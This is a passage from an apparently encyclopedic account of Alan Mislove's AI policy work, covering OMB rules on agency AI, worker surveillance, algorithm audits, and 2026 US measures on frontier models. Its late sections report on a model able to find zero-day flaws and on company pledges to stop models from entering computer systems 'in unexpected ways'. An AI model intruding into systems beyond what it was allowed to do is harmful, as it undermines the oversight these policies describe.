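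The agency then has to test the software. For example, if 100 of every 10,000 claims were fraudulent, and the software caught 90 of those but also flagged 5% of the honest claims, it would flag 495 honest claimants. About 85% of the people whose payments stopped would have done nothing wrong. An agency that measured only how much fraud the software caught would miss this. Young also required agencies to compare the software's performance across demographic groups and to check for proxies for traits such as race. If an agency can't adequately reduce a risk of unlawful discrimination, it has to stop using the software for decisions.

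The consultation rules are looser here than for most uses. The agency doesn't have to consult the people it is investigating, but it should consider when to ask civil society groups or academics about the software's effects.

If a claimant loses her payment once the software is in use, the agency must notify her. OMB's examples of adverse decisions include denying benefits and "deeming a transaction fraudulent". The agency may delay the notice if immediate notice would interfere with an active law enforcement investigation. The notice must include instructions for contacting the agency and information about any right to appeal. The agency has to give her an explanation only if another rule already entitles her to one.

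If she contests the decision, a person should consider her case "where practicable", and the agency can use its existing appeals process to do this. She cannot opt out of the software, because OMB exempted AI used solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud. The exemption would not apply if the agency also used the software to decide who is eligible. Even then, the Chief AI Officer could waive the opt-out if it would cause the agency undue hardship.

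Mislove described these two protections to El País, and both depended on the agency following its instructions. OMB wrote that the memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for the public". If the agency never sent the notice, the claimant would have to find another law to sue under.

### Worker surveillance and privacy technology

Mislove is listed as the contact for an earlier OSTP project, a request for information about how employers use automated tools to monitor and manage workers (Federal Register, 2023). Mulligan, then the deputy chief technology officer for policy, and Jenny Yang, who advised the president on racial justice, announced it on 1 May 2023 in *Hearing from the American People* (Mulligan and Yang, 2023). The Economic Policy Institute addressed its response, *EPI comment regarding OSTP Request for Information on automated worker surveillance*, to "Dr. Mislove".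 He evidently had some responsibility for the project, but he didn't necessarily write the notice.

OSTP linked the request to the Blueprint's statement that people should be free from unchecked surveillance. Its examples included call centers where software judges customers' emotions and lawyers whose cameras check that their eyes are on the screen. OSTP asked workers whether their employers had used monitoring during union drives or to justify discipline. It asked vendors how they, employers and workers audit the products. In June, OSTP's *Request for Information* (2023) extended the deadline by two weeks, to 29 June, and still listed Mislove as the contact.

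Biden's order later required the Labor Department to make clear that employers who monitor workers with AI must still pay them for all the hours they work. OSTP had raised the same issue in its notice, but there is no direct evidence that responses to the notice led to that provision.

OSTP's *Request for Information; National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published that May, had a different contact, Nik Marda, and does not mention Mislove. Its 29 questions ranged from national security to jobs. OSTP said it would also use responses from the worker-surveillance project, which Mislove handled, in developing a national AI strategy.

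His privacy work in 2024 is less clearly documented. The IEEE workshop program from that May says only that he worked "to improve privacy protections for all Americans". The clearest example of his office's work on privacy is a research network on privacy-enhancing technologies, which Biden's order had directed the National Science Foundation to fund. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Launches Effort to Advance Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2024) announced the network that July, with a workshop in the White House complex. OSTP hosted the workshop, but that doesn't establish what Mislove did for it.

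The other account, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Connecting Experts to Make Privacy-Enhancing Tech and AI Work for Everyone*, reports that experts wanted regulators to specify how organizations could use these tools to comply with privacy law. Some said that no one wanted to "go first".

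## Repeal, replacement and Mislove's views since leaving, 2024 to 2026

Mislove described his White House job in a keynote on 4 November 2024, the day before the election that returned Donald Trump to the presidency. The talk opened the Internet Measurement Conference in Madrid, a meeting for researchers who study networks and online systems. The proceedings, ACM's *IMC '24* (2024), list it as "What I Learned at the White House", with a subtitle about why measurement researchers should engage with policy. The program from SIGCOMM (2024), a professional group for network researchers, lists the talk at 75 minutes.

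In his abstract, Mislove argued that technical experts need to be "in the room where it happens", not only in the public conversation about new technologies, because governments act through laws, regulations and executive policy. He suggested several ways to get involved, with different levels of commitment: answering a government request for information, joining a collaborative research project, doing a tour of service (a temporary government job like his own), or moving into government permanently. Mislove had been the contact for OSTP's 2023 request for information about worker surveillance.

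Mislove discussed policy work at a roundtable held by Khoury College, Northeastern's computer science school. Murphy's *Khoury policy roundtable* gives the date as 18 March but omits the year. It was most likely 2025, since Mislove was still at the White House in March 2024 and the speakers described uncertain federal funding and ongoing legal challenges, though 2026 would also fit. Mislove advised that researchers who want to work on policy can look to states, local governments and foundations for money. He and three colleagues who had worked or advised in Washington also said that lawmakers were eager to hear from computer scientists.

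### When a difference is evidence of discrimination

In his El País interview, published two weeks after the keynote, Mislove supported notice and appeal for government systems but was much more cautious about what people can conclude from their own experience. He told Pérez Colomé that seeing a difference doesn't mean the algorithm is to blame.

One of his examples was a chart circulating on X, formerly Twitter, that appeared to show the platform recommending more right-wing content. Mislove said this might be true, but right-wing users might also simply be more active there. He didn't know which explanation was correct and said he could design an experiment to find out.

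A chart of the feed alone can't show whether the ranking algorithm made it lean right, because the chart leaves out the posts that X could have shown. As a hypothetical example, if right-wing accounts wrote 60% of the posts available to someone and 60% of the posts in that person's feed, the feed would lean right even if the algorithm favored neither side. If they wrote 60% of the available posts but 75% of the feed, the algorithm would be much more likely to be a cause.

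Mislove had run into the same problem about ten years earlier, when people complained that two shoppers could search for the same flight and get different prices. His team spent a year designing experiments and controlling variables, and found that almost all of the differences were due to chance. Some apps, however, changed the price depending on whether the customer used a phone or a computer, and others depending on the country the customer seemed to be in. Mislove thought companies were usually just experimenting.

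An auditor can separate chance from discrimination by running pairs of identical searches at the same moment. If the prices in those pairs differ 5% of the time, then a 6% rate of difference between a phone and a computer means very little, while a 30% rate would need an explanation. A customer who compares prices with a friend lacks this baseline.

He was similarly skeptical that phones secretly record conversations to choose ads. People remember the one ad that matched something they had said and forget the many remarks that no ad matched. Colleagues of his tested mobile apps and found none that secretly recorded, though some behaved terribly in other ways. Data companies do sometimes work out who lives together, so one partner's search can lead to an ad on the other's phone.

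This standard takes a long time to meet. Mislove said that researchers need months or years to understand one of these systems, and that the system may change while they are still designing the experiment. Even after years of work on algorithms, he didn't think anyone really knew whether they change people's opinions. If regulators waited for a controlled experiment before acting, companies that often change their products would rarely face any rules.

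Notice and appeal avoid part of this problem. Someone who loses a benefit can have a person recheck her case without having to prove discrimination. But appeals correct mistakes one at a time, and a reviewer who sees only her file can't tell whether the software makes more mistakes about people like her than about others. An agency has to test for that separately.

Asked about the next five years, Mislove was both hopeful and pessimistic. He said that the public now knew much more about algorithms and that governments were seriously grappling with them, so governments might strike a balance within five or ten years. But he also said the systems were advancing so fast, and the companies were so powerful, that governments might not keep up.

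### What replaced Biden's rules

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Blueprint did not need to be repealed because it was never binding. On 23 January, Trump signed another order, which told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and gave OMB 60 days to revise its AI memoranda. In the text carried by the legal database Counsel Stack, he called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and said that some existing policies were barriers to innovation.

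M-24-10, OMB's 2024 memorandum on government use of AI, stayed in force after the revocation because OMB had also relied on laws passed by Congress, which still required it to give agencies guidance. On 3 April 2025, the new OMB director, Russell Vought, replaced the memorandum with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, usually called M-25-21.

Vought kept more of the old system than Trump's criticism of Biden's policies might suggest. Agencies still have Chief AI Officers, who can waive requirements, and must still follow minimum practices for the most consequential uses. Vought's main structural change was to merge rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one category, "high-impact AI". The "principal basis" test still applies.

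The individual safeguards fared differently:

| Safeguard | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Realistic testing before use, then monitoring | Kept |
| Impact assessment | Required before use | Kept, including effects on privacy and civil rights |
| Notice | Agencies must tell people about adverse decisions | No separate duty |
| Human review | Trained staff oversee the system | Kept |
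| Appeal | Human review of contested decisions, where practicable | Kept, where appropriate |
| Discrimination | Checks for proxies and for gaps between groups | No specific checks |
| Opt-out | A human alternative, where practicable | No general duty |

M-25-21 kept the rule closest to Mislove's research, which requires agencies to test a vendor's system from the outside when they can't get its code, model or data. It also extended the appeal requirement, which M-24-10 had applied only to rights-impacting AI, to everything in the merged category.

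The largest loss is in protection against discrimination. Agencies must still consider civil rights in their impact assessments and watch for effects that may violate civil rights law. But OMB no longer tells them to compare results across demographic groups or to look for data that stands in for race. A careful agency would probably do both anyway, since it is hard to assess the effect on civil rights without them, but an agency that doesn't want to find discrimination can now more easily avoid looking for it.

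The loss of notice also weakens the appeals that remain. Other laws often require an ordinary denial letter, so a claimant may still learn that she has lost a benefit. But if the letter doesn't mention software, she may not know to ask whether the software was wrong.

Vought gave agencies one year, until 3 April 2026, to put the minimum practices for high-impact AI in place. It is unclear how many had complied by late 2026. The public inventories of agencies' AI uses are a place to start, but agencies write the entries themselves. An agency can also reduce its obligations by deciding that a use isn't high-impact, granting a waiver, or running the system as a limited pilot, so a fair assessment of compliance would have to examine those decisions as well as the number of completed assessments.

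### Claude Mythos and the 2026 order

For more than a year, the Trump administration opposed most new AI rules and threatened to sue states that made their own. This began to change in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find unknown security flaws in software. Anthropic released it only to selected companies, including Apple and Microsoft, so they could look for weaknesses first.

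Press reports in May said the White House was considering government review of new models before release. The Week's commentary roundup, *AI*, quoted Tina Nguyen of The Verge, who gave two reasons for this besides Mythos. Other countries had begun to write their own rules, and David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had argued for light regulation as Trump's AI adviser, had lost that post in March.

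Mislove also thought that Mythos was the likely reason. He told Northeastern Global News that researchers find unknown flaws, or "zero days", all the time, but he found it notable that Anthropic claimed Mythos had found them in widely used code that people had been able to inspect for years. He said the administration had been focused on "winning the AI war" and that "this is them coming face to face with reality".

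He was glad about the change and saw a role for the government in testing, because on some issues it has "the right combination of expertise and positionality". He didn't elaborate, but there is a reasonable case for this. Intelligence agencies know about attacks and weaknesses that a company may not, and they don't lose sales if a launch is late. His colleague Usama Fayyad doubted that the agencies could vet models quickly or competently enough, and preferred that Congress make it easier to hold developers legally responsible for harm.

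These remarks are Mislove's clearest connection to AI safety in the sense of preventing catastrophic misuse or loss of control. They are brief, and he didn't say which tests he would want or whether companies should have to take part. His El País interview eighteen months earlier covered feeds, prices, ads and personal data, but not models that could attack computer systems. He made these remarks before Trump signed the order, so his approval of the change in attitude isn't an endorsement of the order itself.

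Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, wrote that the delay reportedly followed calls from Sacks and other technology figures. Ben Yelin, a co-host of the N2K CyberWire podcast episode *Changes to US AI policy landscape* (2026), said the earlier version would have given the government 90 days to review a model. Companies objected that this was too long in such a fast-moving market. The final version allowed up to 30 days, which Yelin thought might be too short to find some flaws that a longer review would catch.

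Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Its binding requirements apply to federal agencies, which had 30 days to strengthen their cyber defenses and set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury with two security agencies, to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The cybersecurity agency CISA also had to help organizations such as rural hospitals and community banks get better defensive tools, including advanced models where appropriate.

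Agencies then had until the start of August to create a way of reviewing new models:

1. They develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and set a threshold above which it counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
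4. The government and the developer choose which partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get the model early.

Developers don't have to do any of this. Trump wrote that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Under Biden's order, companies had to report on their largest models but were not asked to hand over a model before release. Trump's order therefore provides for more access, but with less legal force. It also doesn't restore the safeguards on discrimination and notice that OMB had dropped a year earlier, because its tests concern cyberattacks rather than decisions about benefits or jobs.

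In another provision, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The statutes he listed include the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Mislove had challenged in court. The instruction makes the act's boundaries more important to researchers who use AI agents to test other companies' systems, but it doesn't make anything newly illegal, so an ordinary algorithm audit is no more of a crime than before.

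### A hidden framework and a voluntary accord

The administration finished the review framework at about the time the order required. An official confirmed this to reporters on 3 August but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News later reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the document had not been published. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who could read it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

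Conner called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, although Trump had explicitly said it was not one. The disagreement is about how much choice companies have in practice. Ethan Cook, a guest on the June podcast, speculated that companies that have or want government business wouldn't treat the reviews as optional. The tests have to stay at least partly secret because they could show attackers what to try. That is a weaker reason to hide the rest of the framework, and unless the rest is published, outsiders can't tell how much pressure companies are under.

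On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on a separate set of safety pledges, which The Straits Times described as voluntary in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which later announcements list as SpaceX. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball described a four-point plan based on independent audits and internal controls, and concluded that the United States was sticking with self-regulation.

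Days later, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). OSTP, where Mislove had worked, wasn't leading the effort, though its director, Michael Kratsios, attended the task force's meeting with the companies on 3 December.

At that meeting, the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. By the same date, they are to announce plans for controls to keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by then.

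These audits will differ from the ones Mislove is known for. He and his co-authors tested Facebook without its help and published what they found. An auditor hired by OpenAI or Google may see much more of the system, but the company chooses and pays the auditor. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that the auditors don't have to finish by any particular date. None of the deadlines she listed requires a company to publish the results.
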